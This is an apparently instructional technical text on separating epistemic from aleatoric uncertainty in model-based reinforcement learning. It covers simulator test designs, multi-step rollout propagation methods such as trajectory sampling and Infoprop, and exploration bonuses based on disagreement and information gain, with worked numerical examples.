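A high correlation between estimated epistemic uncertainty and prediction error doesn't prove that the estimates are separate. If the tester measures error against noisy outcomes, an epistemic estimate that has absorbed noise will rank the errors better. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) proposes criteria for agents that predict rewards without a dynamics model. Under these criteria, epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains for longer in one environment and be higher in very different ones. Meeting both conditions doesn't prove separation either, because total uncertainty could also meet them.

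### A test for a simulator with adjustable noise

A simulator removes most of these difficulties, because the tester sets the noise and can switch it off to see the true average outcome. The following design varies both data and noise within a single model, combining the strengths of the two classification studies.

In this experiment, the cart's floor has four bays with different drifts. Two bays have 25 recordings each and the other two have 100 each, and one bay in each pair is rough. The table shows what exact inference would give if the model learned each bay's drift separately and knew the noise.

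| Bay | Recordings | Noise variance (m²) | Epistemic variance (m²) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.005 |
| B | 25 | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.020 |
| C | 100 | 0.16 | 0.0016 | 0.005 |
| D | 25 | 0.16 | 0.0064 | 0.020 |

Bays A and B differ only in the amount of data, so their predicted noise variances should match. A higher value in B means that the variance output includes model error, and a clearly lower one means that the network has overfitted. Bays B and C are the most informative pair. C has four times the noise variance but also four times the data, so the epistemic variance is the same in both. If the ensemble disagrees more in C, noise is inflating the epistemic estimate. For mutual information, the bays to compare are A and C, or B and D.

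A real network applies what it learns in one bay to the others, so its epistemic variance won't match the table exactly. To measure what the variance should be, the tester can switch off the noise and take the squared difference between the ensemble's mean prediction and the simulator's output. This is the true model error. Its average over many training runs, each with fresh recordings, should be close to the average disagreement between ensemble members. If the error is much larger, the members share an error that does not show up in their disagreement.

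The number of runs matters because the disagreement among five members is imprecise, with a relative standard error of about 71%. Ten independent runs reduce this to about 22%, which is enough to detect a fourfold difference but not a 20% difference. The bays should swap roles between runs, in case one is harder to learn. All runs should use the same architecture, initial scale and number of updates. The whole test is worth repeating with shorter and longer training, because changing the training length reversed the error in the classifiers.

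The tester can raise the noise in steps to see how the estimates respond over a wider range. Four levels are probably enough, since de Jong and colleagues got within 0.05 of their ten-level score with four on CIFAR-10. Correlation is a poor summary of the results because an epistemic estimate that rises by only 1% at every step still has a correlation near 1. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a study of classifiers with noisy labels, instead divides the percentage increase in the epistemic estimate by the percentage increase in the aleatoric one. For the cart with a fixed number of recordings, the correct ratio is 1 for variance and 0 for mutual information.

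Two further runs check for faults that the four bays would miss. In one, the tester puts a wall in bay A and leaves the noise unchanged. The predicted noise near the wall should stay at 0.04, and any increase is model error mislabeled as noise. In the other, the tester replaces some of the independent noise with a gust that lasts for a whole recording session. More recordings from that session will make the ensemble members agree more closely but won't reduce the error the gust causes.

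## Carrying the split through multi-step predictions

A planner usually has to predict further ahead than the next second, so it uses a rollout, a multi-step prediction that feeds each predicted state back into the model as the input for the next step. Noise and ignorance build up at different rates, so a split between them that is right for one step can be badly wrong after thirty.

### Persistent and independent error

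When errors add up from step to step, as they do in the cart's position, independent noise partly cancels. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 at each step, its variance after 25 steps is 25 × 0.01 = 0.25, which is a standard deviation of 0.5. A constant model error of 0.1 per step is just as small in a one-step test, but it doesn't cancel, so it grows to 2.5 after 25 steps.

For the cart, with noise variance $\sigma^2$ per second and epistemic variance $s^2$ in the drift, the position $T$ seconds ahead has a variance of

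$$T\sigma^2 + T^2 s^2$$

After $n$ recordings, $s^2 = \sigma^2/n$, so the epistemic and aleatoric terms are equal at $T = n$. With a hundred recordings, epistemic uncertainty accounts for 1% of the variance one second ahead and half of it a hundred seconds ahead. A rollout that treats epistemic uncertainty as fresh noise at each step gives a total variance of $T(\sigma^2 + s^2)$, so the epistemic share stays at 1% at every horizon.

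*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a low average one-step error does not show that a model is safe, and recommends checking how the coverage of the predicted intervals changes with rollout depth. For example, after four recordings of the cart, the correct standard deviation is 22 cm one second ahead and 2.69 m after 25 seconds. Treating ignorance as fresh noise at each step also gives 22 cm at one second, but only 1.12 m at 25. Intervals extending two of these standard deviations either side of the prediction would contain the true position about 95% of the time at one second, but only about 59% of the time at 25.

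Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the effect in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*. They simulated 20,000 trajectories of a system whose state shrinks by 5% at every step and then receives an unknown offset. The trajectories spread much further when each one kept its own offset than when the offset changed at every step, although the one-step variance was the same. The shrinking limits the spread in both cases. A constant offset of 0.1 eventually shifts the state by 0.1/0.05 = 2, while independent offsets with a standard deviation of 0.1 give the state a standard deviation of only 0.32.

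A persistent error in the shrinkage factor can make the state grow when the model predicts decay. If the true factor is 1.05 instead of 0.95, the state more than triples in 25 steps, while the model predicts a fall to 28% of its starting value. In a system that overcorrects, however, persistent errors can build up less than independent ones. If each step halves the state and flips its sign, a constant error of 0.1 mostly cancels itself out and settles at 0.067, less than the 0.115 that independent errors produce.

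Real model errors are usually neither constant nor independent. In a Gaussian process, the length scale sets how far the state must move before the error changes. Hewing and colleagues found that errors behaved like a constant offset with a length scale of 10 and like independent noise at each step with a length scale of 0.1. The one-number drift model on the two-slope floor also falls between these extremes. Its errors have opposite signs in the two halves of the room, so when a cart crosses the whole room, the later errors partly cancel the earlier ones.

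### Drawing one function for the whole rollout

Drawing one plausible dynamics function and using it for every step keeps persistent error consistent across the prediction. This is awkward for a Gaussian process, because a draw has to specify the function at every state. Hewing and colleagues describe a method that avoids this by treating each sampled state as new data. With four recordings, the cart's next displacement has a variance of 0.05. The sampler draws a displacement, counts it as a fifth recording, and draws the following displacement from the updated posterior, whose drift variance is 0.04/5 = 0.008. An unusually large first displacement therefore makes later ones larger, and the variance after 25 seconds is the correct 7.25 m².

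The computation grows with the cube of the number of steps. A faster method approximates the function by a weighted sum of simple curves and draws the weights once per rollout, so the computation grows linearly with the number of steps. Ten curves were enough in these small examples, though Hewing and colleagues expect complex systems to need hundreds or thousands. They also derived a direct formula based on linearisation, which was almost perfect for the constant offset but made significant errors when the shrinkage factor was unknown.

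In *The Past Does Matter*, Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022) show that many earlier methods for propagating uncertainty wrongly assumed successive predicted states to be independent. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) still lists neglecting these correlations as a disadvantage of chaining one-step predictions, and adds that how much this matters depends on the kind of uncertainty in the system.

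### Trajectory sampling

Drawing a function from an ensemble is easy because each member is a function. In 2018, Chua and colleagues built PETS around a method called trajectory sampling, which starts with many copies of the current state, called particles. At each step, an ensemble member predicts a Gaussian for each particle, and the particle moves to a sample from it.

TS1 picks a new ensemble member at random for every particle at every step, so differences between members behave like fresh noise. One particle might follow a member with a high drift, then one with a low drift, and end up near the middle. The final spread includes both noise and epistemic uncertainty, and the particles don't show how much came from each.

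In the other version, TS∞, each particle keeps the same member for the whole rollout. Chua and colleagues' rationale is that the true dynamics don't change over time. Keeping the same member also makes the two kinds of uncertainty separable. The average variance among particles that share a member estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance between the members' average particle positions estimates the epistemic part.

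PETS used 20 particles and five members, so each member had only four particles, which biases the epistemic estimate upward. For the cart with a hundred recordings, the noise variance 25 seconds ahead is 1.0 m² and the epistemic variance is 0.25 m². With four particles, each member's average position still has a noise variance of 1.0/4 = 0.25 m², so the variance between members is about 0.5 m², twice the correct value. Subtracting the within-member variance divided by the number of particles per member removes the bias.

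The choice between the two versions mattered little in PETS's own tests. Chua and colleagues compared several ways of propagating uncertainty and found that the type of model affected the reward much more. But PETS carries out only the first action of each plan and then plans again, so it can correct many long-range mistakes before they matter.

Propagating some uncertainty did help with long plans. When the planning horizon was too long, an agent that followed only the average prediction did badly on half-cheetah, while PETS did not. Chua and colleagues explain that the particles spread out until the predicted reward for distant steps hardly depends on the actions, so steps that the model can't predict have little influence on which actions the planner chooses.

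TS1 has remained the usual choice. *All Models are Wrong*, the 2026 paper by Frauenknecht and colleagues, describes trajectory sampling as the typical way to propagate a probabilistic ensemble, with a footnote specifying TS1. Sharma and Precup plan with a single Gaussian that has the mixture's mean and covariance, instead of sampling members. Any planner that chains such Gaussians adds the members' disagreement to the noise at every step, so it computes the same 1.12 m for the cart as TS1 does.

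### Nested sampling

For Bayesian networks, Depeweg and colleagues made the separation part of the sampling design in 2018. They draw $M$ sets of weights from the approximate posterior. For each set they run $N$ rollouts with the weights fixed and the noise drawn anew at every step. The costs at time $t$ fill a table with $M$ rows and $N$ columns, and the law of total variance splits it:

$$\text{epistemic} = \mathrm{Var}_m\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n c_{mn}(t)\right), \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{Var}_n\left(c_{mn}(t)\right)$$

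Each row shows what could happen if one set of weights were right, and differences between the row averages reflect uncertainty about which set is right. The table can hold positions or any other quantity instead of costs. *HopCast* (2025) describes the same scheme for ensembles, with $P$ particles on each of $M$ models, giving $P \times M$ trajectories.

The two sample sizes control different errors. Raising $N$ reduces the leftover noise in the row averages that inflated the epistemic estimate in the PETS example, but it doesn't make up for a small $M$. With five sets of weights, the epistemic variance stays as imprecise as the disagreement among five ensemble members.

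Depeweg and colleagues apply the split at each time step and then add up the results over the rollout. Splitting only the total cost could miss large swings, since a high cost at one step can offset a low cost at another.

They also connect the epistemic term to model bias, which they define as the squared difference between the expected cost on the real system and the expected cost under the model. If the true weights were a draw from the approximate posterior, the epistemic variance would equal this squared difference on average. This condition is hard to meet. If every set of weights underestimates the drift by 30 cm per second, the row averages agree, so the table doesn't show that a 25-second rollout ends 7.5 m short.

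### Members that reach different states

Over several steps, the aleatoric term also depends on epistemic uncertainty, even if every member has learned the noise perfectly. Suppose the floor is smooth for the first 10 m, with a noise variance of 0.04 m² per second, and rough after that, with 0.4 m² per second. Two members model the floor and its noise identically, but one predicts that the cart drifts at 0.3 m per second and the other predicts 0.5. In 25 seconds, the slower predicted cart travels 7.5 m, stays on the smooth floor and accumulates a noise variance of 1.0 m². The faster one reaches the rough floor after 20 seconds and, ignoring small variations in when it crosses, accumulates 0.8 + 2.0 = 2.8 m².

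The nested scheme reports an epistemic variance of 6.25 and an aleatoric variance of 1.9, the average of 1.0 and 2.8. Once the agent has measured the drift, the aleatoric variance will change to one of those two values, even though the measurement reveals nothing about the noise. This happens because the one-step definition of aleatoric uncertainty holds only for a known state, and the later states in a rollout are uncertain. Noise can also affect the epistemic variance, by carrying some particles into parts of the room where the members disagree more.

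Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, deal with this by measuring the two kinds of uncertainty on separate rollouts. Their particles switch between ensemble members at random, as in TS1. To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, they average the predicted noise variance at each step over all the states the particles have reached, so the estimate reflects both floors. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they propagate mean predictions without noise and measure how much the members' outputs differ along that path.

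Their aleatoric number measures only the noise that enters at a given step, so a designer who wants the accumulated variance has to add up the steps. For a cart on the smooth floor, the number is 0.04 at every step. Their epistemic number is the variance of the members' means plus the variance of the members' noise variances. These two terms have different units (m² and m⁴), so their relative weight depends on the scale of the data.

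### Infoprop

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that TS1 rollouts spread too widely, whereas Hewing and colleagues found that redrawing the error at every step makes the spread too narrow. The table resolves this apparent contradiction for the cart, 25 seconds ahead after four recordings.

| Rollout | Variance (m²) | Standard deviation (m) |
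|---|---|---|
| Noise alone, as in repeated runs of the real cart | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New drift at every step (TS1) | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| One drift for the whole rollout (TS∞) | 7.25 | 2.69 |

TS1's predictions spread more widely than the real cart's behaviour varies from run to run, but not widely enough to cover the agent's full uncertainty about where the cart will be. Frauenknecht and colleagues want rollouts that match the real cart's behaviour, because they use them to train a policy. In this approach, called Dyna-style learning, the agent trains mostly on transitions that the model generates, so it learns the wrong things when model error distorts them. Their method, Infoprop, tries to remove epistemic uncertainty from the simulated states while keeping track of how much there was.

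At each step, Infoprop begins by fusing the members' predictions. For one state variable, the fused variance and mean are

$$\bar\sigma^2 = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \frac{1}{\sigma_m^2}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \bar\mu = \bar\sigma^2 \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \frac{\mu_m}{\sigma_m^2}$$

This rule, covariance intersection, comes from sensor fusion and suits readings whose errors are correlated in an unknown way. Members that predict less noise get more weight. The disagreement, measured around the fused mean, is

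$$\sigma_\Delta^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2$$

On the smooth floor, the five members predict 0.8 to 1.2 m. Their fused mean is 1.0 m, the fused variance is 0.04 and the disagreement is 0.02.

Infoprop then draws a state $\hat{s}$ from a randomly chosen member, exactly as TS1 would. It doesn't move there. It treats $\hat{s}$ as a noisy reading of the state that the real system would have reached, with the disagreement as the variance of the reading error. A Kalman update, the standard formula for combining an estimate with a noisy reading, gives the distribution from which Infoprop draws the next state:

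$$\mathcal{N}\left(\bar\mu + K(\hat{s} - \bar\mu),\; (1 - K)\bar\sigma^2\right), \qquad K = \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2}$$

On the smooth floor, $K$ is 2/3. If the sample is 1.3 m, the next state comes from a Gaussian with mean 1.2 m and variance 0.0133. Over many samples, the next states have a variance of $(2/3)^2 \times 0.06 + 0.0133 = 0.04$, so the rollout includes the noise but not the disagreement.

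Drawing directly from the fused Gaussian would produce the same distribution of states, but going through $\hat{s}$ gives the leftover variance $(1-K)\bar\sigma^2$ a meaning. This variance is zero when the members agree perfectly, because the noise can then be recovered exactly from the sample. When they disagree, part of the sample's deviation could be model error. Infoprop expresses this ambiguity as an entropy, dividing the state into small bins to keep the entropy finite. With 1 cm bins, the entropy is 5.58 bits for the five members, and it would be 3.04 bits if their disagreement were 0.0004. Summing the entropy over the steps gives the information lost along the rollout.

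Two rules decide when to stop:

- A rollout ends when the entropy of a single step exceeds a threshold, which keeps it in regions where the model is accurate.
- It also ends when the sum of the entropies exceeds another threshold, which limits the build-up of small errors.

Frauenknecht and colleagues set both thresholds from the recorded data after each retraining. The single-step threshold is the 99th percentile of the entropies on the recorded transitions, and the threshold for the summed entropy is 100 times the 1st percentile. Each state variable has its own pair of thresholds, and exceeding any one of them ends the rollout.

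### Where Infoprop can go wrong

Infoprop assumes that, in the region where it uses the model, the networks don't underestimate the noise and their bias is negligible. The fusion rule makes the assumption about noise especially important. If one of five members predicts a variance of 4 and the others predict 0.04, the fused variance is 0.05, much better than the plain average of 0.83. But if one member's variance collapses to 0.0001 while the others stay at 0.04, the fused variance drops to 0.0005, and that member's mean almost entirely determines the fused mean.

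The assumption about bias matters when the model's error persists from step to step. With four recordings, an Infoprop rollout would predict the cart's position after 25 seconds with a spread of 1 m, but the centre of that prediction would typically be off by 2.5 m. The spread is right for training data but far too small for a safety margin. The sum of entropies doesn't estimate the 2.5 m error either. It grows in proportion to the number of steps because its derivation treats the model's error at each step as a new draw.

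The single-step entropy also has a ceiling, since the leftover variance can't exceed the fused noise variance. On the smooth floor, increasing the members' disagreement from 14 cm to 10 m raises the entropy only from 5.58 to 6.37 bits. Where the members predict a noise variance of 0.0004, the entropy can't exceed 3.05 bits, so a threshold of 5 bits would never stop a rollout there. *All Models are Wrong* mentions that the rule can use other measures of disagreement. One of these, the pairwise comparison of Gaussians that Frauenknecht and colleagues used in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), has no such ceiling.

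The rule for the sum lets a rollout lose up to 100 times the 1st percentile, and the number of steps this allows depends on the size of the bins. With 1 cm bins, if the 1st percentile is 3.04 bits and a rollout loses 5.58 bits per step, it can run for 54 steps. With 1 mm bins, both figures rise by 3.32 bits and the same rollout can run for 71 steps.

### Infoprop's results

The simplest test was a one-dimensional random walk with a deliberately small model, an ensemble of five networks with two hidden units each. Over 100 steps, the TS1 rollouts quickly spread beyond the real ones, while the Infoprop rollouts stayed close to them but were slightly too wide.

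Frauenknecht and colleagues then used Infoprop to train policies for simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with five random seeds per experiment. The comparison included two earlier Dyna-style methods that redraw the member at every step. MBPO uses rollouts of a scheduled length, while MACURA, the 2024 method, stops a rollout when the members' predictions for a single step differ too much. On hopper, a one-legged robot, MBPO's states were widely scattered after 11 steps and MACURA stopped its rollouts within 10, but Infoprop's rollouts ran for up to 100 steps and stayed close to the recorded states.

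Policies trained with Infoprop did as well as MACURA's or better, and much better than MBPO's. Average rollouts were longer on every task except ant, a four-legged robot, where they became shorter during training. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to its earliest data.

Cleaner rollouts don't guarantee a better policy. On the humanoid robot, returns became unstable towards the end of training, although the simulated data still matched the real system. The part of the agent that estimates future reward had probably overfitted. On hopper, lowering the single-step threshold to the 97th percentile gave the cleanest data but also unstable returns, while raising it to the 99.99th made learning more stable than the standard setting.

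These results support Infoprop as a way to make longer rollouts useful, but they are weaker evidence that it separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Without added noise, the variance that Infoprop preserves on the MuJoCo robots is largely learned model error. The comparison of simulated and recorded states also rests mostly on plots of single state variables.

Eisele and colleagues later used the same estimates for safety. They train their safety filter on Infoprop rollouts, and when a rollout reaches the limit on accumulated entropy, they treat it as too long to rely on but not as a failure.

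### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

All these methods assume that a rollout with large errors will eventually reach states where the members disagree. This assumption can fail in models that learn from images. Dreamer, a widely used agent with such a model, compresses camera images into an internal state and trains its policy on rollouts of that state, without generating new images. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues tested whether disagreement follows the true error in such rollouts.

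The researchers trained Dreamer-type models on four simulated control tasks (cartpole, cheetah, hopper and walker), with five random seeds for each and a million environment steps per run. Some models had a Gaussian internal state and others one made of discrete categories. A separate ensemble of five networks predicted the next internal state, and the disagreement between their predictions served as the epistemic estimate. To measure the true error, the researchers trained a decoder to recover the robot's body position from the internal state, then replayed the imagined actions in the simulator and compared the positions.

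For every task and seed, the researchers chose the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement (familiar) and the ten with the highest (unfamiliar), and ran ten 50-step rollouts from each. From the familiar starts, the position error grew steadily while disagreement stayed low and flat. From the unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high and quickly fell to the same low level, while the error kept growing. The result was the same for both kinds of internal state.

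*Biased Dreams* attributes the fall to an attractor effect, in which the model's transitions pull the imagined state towards regions that the training data cover well. For example, if a model is trained on video from the left half of a room, a rollout that starts in the right half might slide into the left half, where all members agree, while the real cart stays on the right. The low disagreement would then apply to a situation that the cart isn't in. In a two-dimensional projection of the internal states, rollouts from unfamiliar starts joined the main flow of the training data. With an ordinary probabilistic ensemble on half-cheetah, by contrast, predictions became unstable and disagreement stayed high. The paper presents these plots as observations, not as proof of the mechanism.

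Part of the gap would appear in any model, because the test compares disagreement about one step with error accumulated over many. The drifting cart's one-step disagreement also stays constant while its position error grows by the same amount every second. That could explain the flat line from familiar starts, but not a fall. Some of the fall could come from how the starting states were selected, since states chosen for extreme disagreement tend to lead to less extreme ones. Neither effect makes low disagreement more useful as a warning, and a stopping rule based on one-step disagreement would have missed most of the later error.

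The ensemble in this test also only scored the rollouts of one main model. Rolling out each member separately, as TS∞ does, would show whether their imagined trajectories diverge even when their one-step predictions agree. They might not diverge if the attractor pulls them all to the same place. *Biased Dreams* suggests that the problem comes from how these models learn their internal states, and that better uncertainty estimates alone would not fix it.

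When the model received a real image at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starting states, and its initial error from unfamiliar ones shrank. Without images, the rollouts also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. This fits the attractor explanation, since a trained agent's data come largely from behaviour that earns high reward. A policy that learns from such rollouts may be rewarded for actions that fail in the real system.

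## Choosing actions by each kind of uncertainty

An agent in a maze may earn its only reward at the exit, and if it moves at random it may never get there. Designers therefore often add a bonus for exploration and have the agent maximise

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{bonus}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much exploration counts. One old choice of bonus, in use since at least 1991, is the error of the agent's own dynamics model. The agent then goes where its predictions fail, and the bonus should fade as the model learns from the failures.

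### The noisy-television problem

The bonus doesn't fade where the error comes from noise. If a television in the maze shows random static, no amount of data lets the model predict the next frame, so the agent gets the most bonus by staying in front of the screen. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) credits this problem to a 2018 paper by Burda and colleagues, and distinguishes a screen that is always on from one that the agent can switch on. In one of its mazes, a random photograph replaced the camera image when the agent stood idle, so the agent could find noise in every room.

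The cart has the same problem on its two floors, where the noise variance is 0.04 m² (smooth) and 0.4 m² (rough). With $n$ recordings, the expected squared error of the next prediction is the noise variance times $1 + 1/n$. This error never drops below 0.4 m² on the rough floor, but is only 0.08 m² on the smooth floor after a single recording. An agent that seeks high prediction error would prefer the rough floor even after a million recordings there.

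Rewarding predictability instead of prediction error doesn't solve the problem. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) compares two small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to catch butterflies that move at random, and a bonus for prediction error makes it chase their motion. A bonus for predictability suits that task, but in the other world, a maze where nothing else moves, the agent can earn that bonus by standing still.

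### Rewarding disagreement

In 2019, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta replaced the prediction-error bonus with the variance of an ensemble's predictions. All members eventually learn to predict the average television frame, so their disagreement goes to zero even though their error doesn't. That year, Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez proposed information gain as the bonus, computed from an ensemble of Gaussian networks. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2023) describes the two methods as similar, differing mainly in how they represent mutual information.

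Plan2Explore (Sekar et al., 2020) applies disagreement to agents that learn from images. It compresses images into an internal state, trains an ensemble to predict the next internal state, and trains a policy on short imagined rollouts with the ensemble's disagreement as the reward. The agent can therefore head for an uncertain place several steps away that it has not yet visited.

Planning more than one step ahead during exploration matters a great deal in some systems. In *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023) had a simulated off-road car explore a large flat area, then used the learned model to drive a race track. A version that planned only one step ahead during exploration never collected high-speed data, and its model couldn't complete a lap.

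Imagined rollouts also expose Plan2Explore to the attractor effect. According to *Biased Dreams*, researchers typically take agreement between latent predictions as evidence that the model reflects the real environment. But if a rollout from an unfamiliar state drifts back to familiar states, the disagreement bonus disappears where the agent should explore. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* reports a partial remedy for ranking errors: giving equal weight to disagreement and to a score for how well the training data cover a situation, which worked better than disagreement alone.

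### Where the next recording teaches more

The five members' disagreement is 0.02 m² on both floors, but the agent learns more from a single recording on the smooth floor. Mutual information is the better guide to where to sample next because, unlike disagreement, it reflects this difference.

The choice of bonus also affects how the agent divides its time in the long run. Suppose the agent starts with one recording of each floor, knows the noise levels, and always visits the floor with the higher bonus. The epistemic variance is the noise variance divided by $n$, so an agent that follows disagreement ends up recording the rough floor ten times as often as the smooth one. With a television a thousand times as noisy as the rest of the room, this agent would spend 99.9% of its time at the screen, even though its uncertainty estimates are perfect. Mutual information here depends only on the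 number of recordings, so an agent that follows it divides its time equally.

If the aim is to minimise the summed squared error of the two average movements, the rough floor should get $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as many recordings as the smooth one. Choosing by disagreement gives the rough floor too many recordings, and choosing by mutual information gives it too few.

### Optimistic active exploration

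Sukhija, Treven and colleagues built an agent called OPAX around information gain. Its aim is a model that is accurate everywhere the agent can go, so that engineers can later use it for tasks they haven't yet specified. For a trajectory of $T$ steps with constant Gaussian noise, they prove that the information gain is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_j^2(x_t, a_t)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

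where $\sigma_j^2$ is the epistemic variance of state variable $j$ and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. OPAX looks for the policy that maximises this bound. Even with constant noise, its plans can differ from those of an agent that adds up disagreement, because the logarithm gives diminishing returns. Two steps with epistemic variance equal to the noise are worth 0.69 nats together, the same as one step with three times the noise. An agent that adds up disagreement would prefer the single step.

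To plan such a trajectory, the agent has to predict where its actions lead, which is what it doesn't yet know. OPAX borrows a solution from Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*. They observe that most algorithms separate the two uncertainties when learning the model but ignore the separation when optimising the policy, which leads to too little exploration. Their planner adds an imaginary control $\eta$ between −1 and 1 for each state variable:

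$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = \mu(\hat{x}_t, a_t) + \beta\,\sigma(\hat{x}_t, a_t)\,\eta_t + w_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's mean prediction, $\sigma$ its epistemic standard deviation, and $\beta$ the width of the confidence band. The planner chooses $\eta$ together with the real action, so it can assume the most favourable outcome consistent with the data. It doesn't choose the noise $w_t$, because it could then plan on favourable noise that it can't bring about.

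For Gaussian processes with common kernels, Sukhija and colleagues prove that the epistemic uncertainty goes to zero at every state and action the agent can reach, provided the true dynamics are as smooth as the kernel assumes. For other models, including neural networks, their general bound requires calibration, meaning that the true function lies within $\beta$ epistemic standard deviations of the mean prediction everywhere. An ensemble whose members share an error can badly violate this condition, as the one-number drift model did on the two-slope floor.

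OPAX and two other active explorers reduced the uncertainty of a pendulum model faster than random actions did. The three performed about equally with Gaussian processes, while OPAX ended with slightly lower uncertainty with probabilistic ensembles. Models from active exploration also worked much better on new tasks than models from an agent trained for a single task with Curi and colleagues' planner. On a simulated arm with four blocks and a 58-dimensional state, OPAX at least matched the best alternative at picking and placing, throwing and flipping. However, the other active explorers differed from OPAX mainly in how they planned, so these results provide little evidence about whether information gain is a better bonus than disagreement.

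### Exploring while pursuing a task

OPAX ignores tasks while it explores. Its 2025 successor adds the epistemic standard deviation to the task reward and plans with the mean prediction, so it needs no imaginary controls:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(x_t, a_t) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma(x_t, a_t)\rVert\right]$$

*SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a large enough $\lambda$, this sum is, with high probability, an upper bound on the reward the policy would earn. The agent runs the policy with the highest bound. Either the policy is as good as the bound suggests, or the agent collects data where the model was uncertain. For Gaussian processes with common kernels, the average reward per episode then approaches that of the optimal policy. The theory doesn't supply a practical $\lambda$, so the researchers tune it automatically during training.

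The bonus helped most where rewards were sparse. On simulated mountain-car and cartpole tasks, the agent succeeded while versions without the bonus failed. When learning from images, the agent mostly matched Dreamer, but it scored on the Atari game Venture, where Dreamer scored no points. A remote-controlled car using the bonus needed 20 real-world episodes to learn to park by drifting. Without the bonus, the same learner succeeded in one of five attempts and in the other four learned to stay at the starting position.

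An agent that trusts its mean prediction can easily fail by staying still, because the penalty for driving is certain and the benefit is uncertain. *EUBRL* (2025) addresses the same conflict by shifting weight between a reward for epistemic uncertainty and the estimated task reward. The uncertainty reward gets more weight when the agent knows little about a state and action, since the task reward estimate is then unreliable. As evidence accumulates, weight shifts to the task reward.

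### Paying for the same information once

The OPAX bound adds up the steps as if each were the agent's first look. A plan that circles one uncertain corner of a room for 15 steps therefore gets nearly full credit 15 times. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, correct for this by checking whether the ensemble members deviate from their average in the same way at different steps. Let $K_{jt}$ be the average product of the members' deviations at steps $j$ and $t$, so that $K_{tt}$ is the ordinary disagreement. The reward for step $t$ is

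$$r_t = \ln\left(K_{tt} + \sigma^2 d - \mathbf{k}^\top \tilde{K}^{-1}\mathbf{k}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of state dimensions, $\mathbf{k}$ holds the products with earlier steps, and $\tilde{K}$ is the matrix of products among those steps with $\sigma^2 d$ added to its diagonal. The subtracted term is the part of the disagreement that the earlier steps would already resolve.

Suppose the cart plans two recordings on the smooth floor and the members deviate identically at both. The reward for the first recording exceeds that of a step without disagreement by $\ln(0.06/0.04)$, and the reward for the second exceeds it by $\ln(0.0533/0.04)$. Halving these differences gives 0.20 and 0.14 nats, exactly the values Bayes' rule gives for the two recordings. If the second recording were somewhere with unrelated deviations of the same size, half its excess reward would also be 0.20 nats.

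The agent did much better than Plan2Explore on some tasks. In one maze with many rooms, it succeeded about ten times as often over the course of training. Joseph and colleagues removed parts of the reward on a task where a simulated four-legged robot explores a maze. The correction for repeated information accounted for most of the gain in learning speed, and removing the noise term made no detectable difference.

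That term would not help the cart choose a floor, because it uses a single noise variance for all states. The noise variance averaged over the two floors is 0.22, and the agent would give both the same bonus. To favour the smooth floor, the agent would need a noise estimate that varies with the state.

### When noise remains in the bonus

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of including noise in an exploration bonus. One version of their agent drew a prediction from each of five Gaussian members and used the variance of the draws, which includes both the members' disagreement and their predicted noise. For the cart, this bonus would average 0.052 m² on the smooth floor and 0.34 m² on the rough one. The other version used the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which is related to mutual information and has an exact formula for Gaussian mixtures. It gives 0.21 for the smooth floor and 0.025 for the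 rough one, reversing the ranking.

In the simulated car, with 10% noise in the state measurements, the divergence bonus led to more data from fast turns and skids, and models trained on that data kept improving on the race track. Models trained on data from the mixed bonus improved at first but got worse after 100 rounds of exploration. Kim and colleagues suggest that the mixed-bonus agent kept collecting data from ordinary driving, so its model increasingly fitted ordinary driving at the expense of the important manoeuvres. They used one fixed random seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

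Noise also degrades disagreement, though less. Hou and colleagues gave a simulated mountain car an extra control that freezes the car and replaces its observation with random numbers. The table shows what share of 100 regions of the state space the agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% ± 9.1 | 67.0% ± 14.6 |
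| Disagreement | 91.2% ± 2.0 | 61.0% ± 5.0 |
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% ± 5.1 | 12.8% ± 3.2 |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise | 33.0% ± 12.3 | 13.2% ± 4.6 |

Some of the fall is unavoidable because a frozen car can't explore. The learned features keep only what the agent can affect, so they don't help when the agent triggers the noise.

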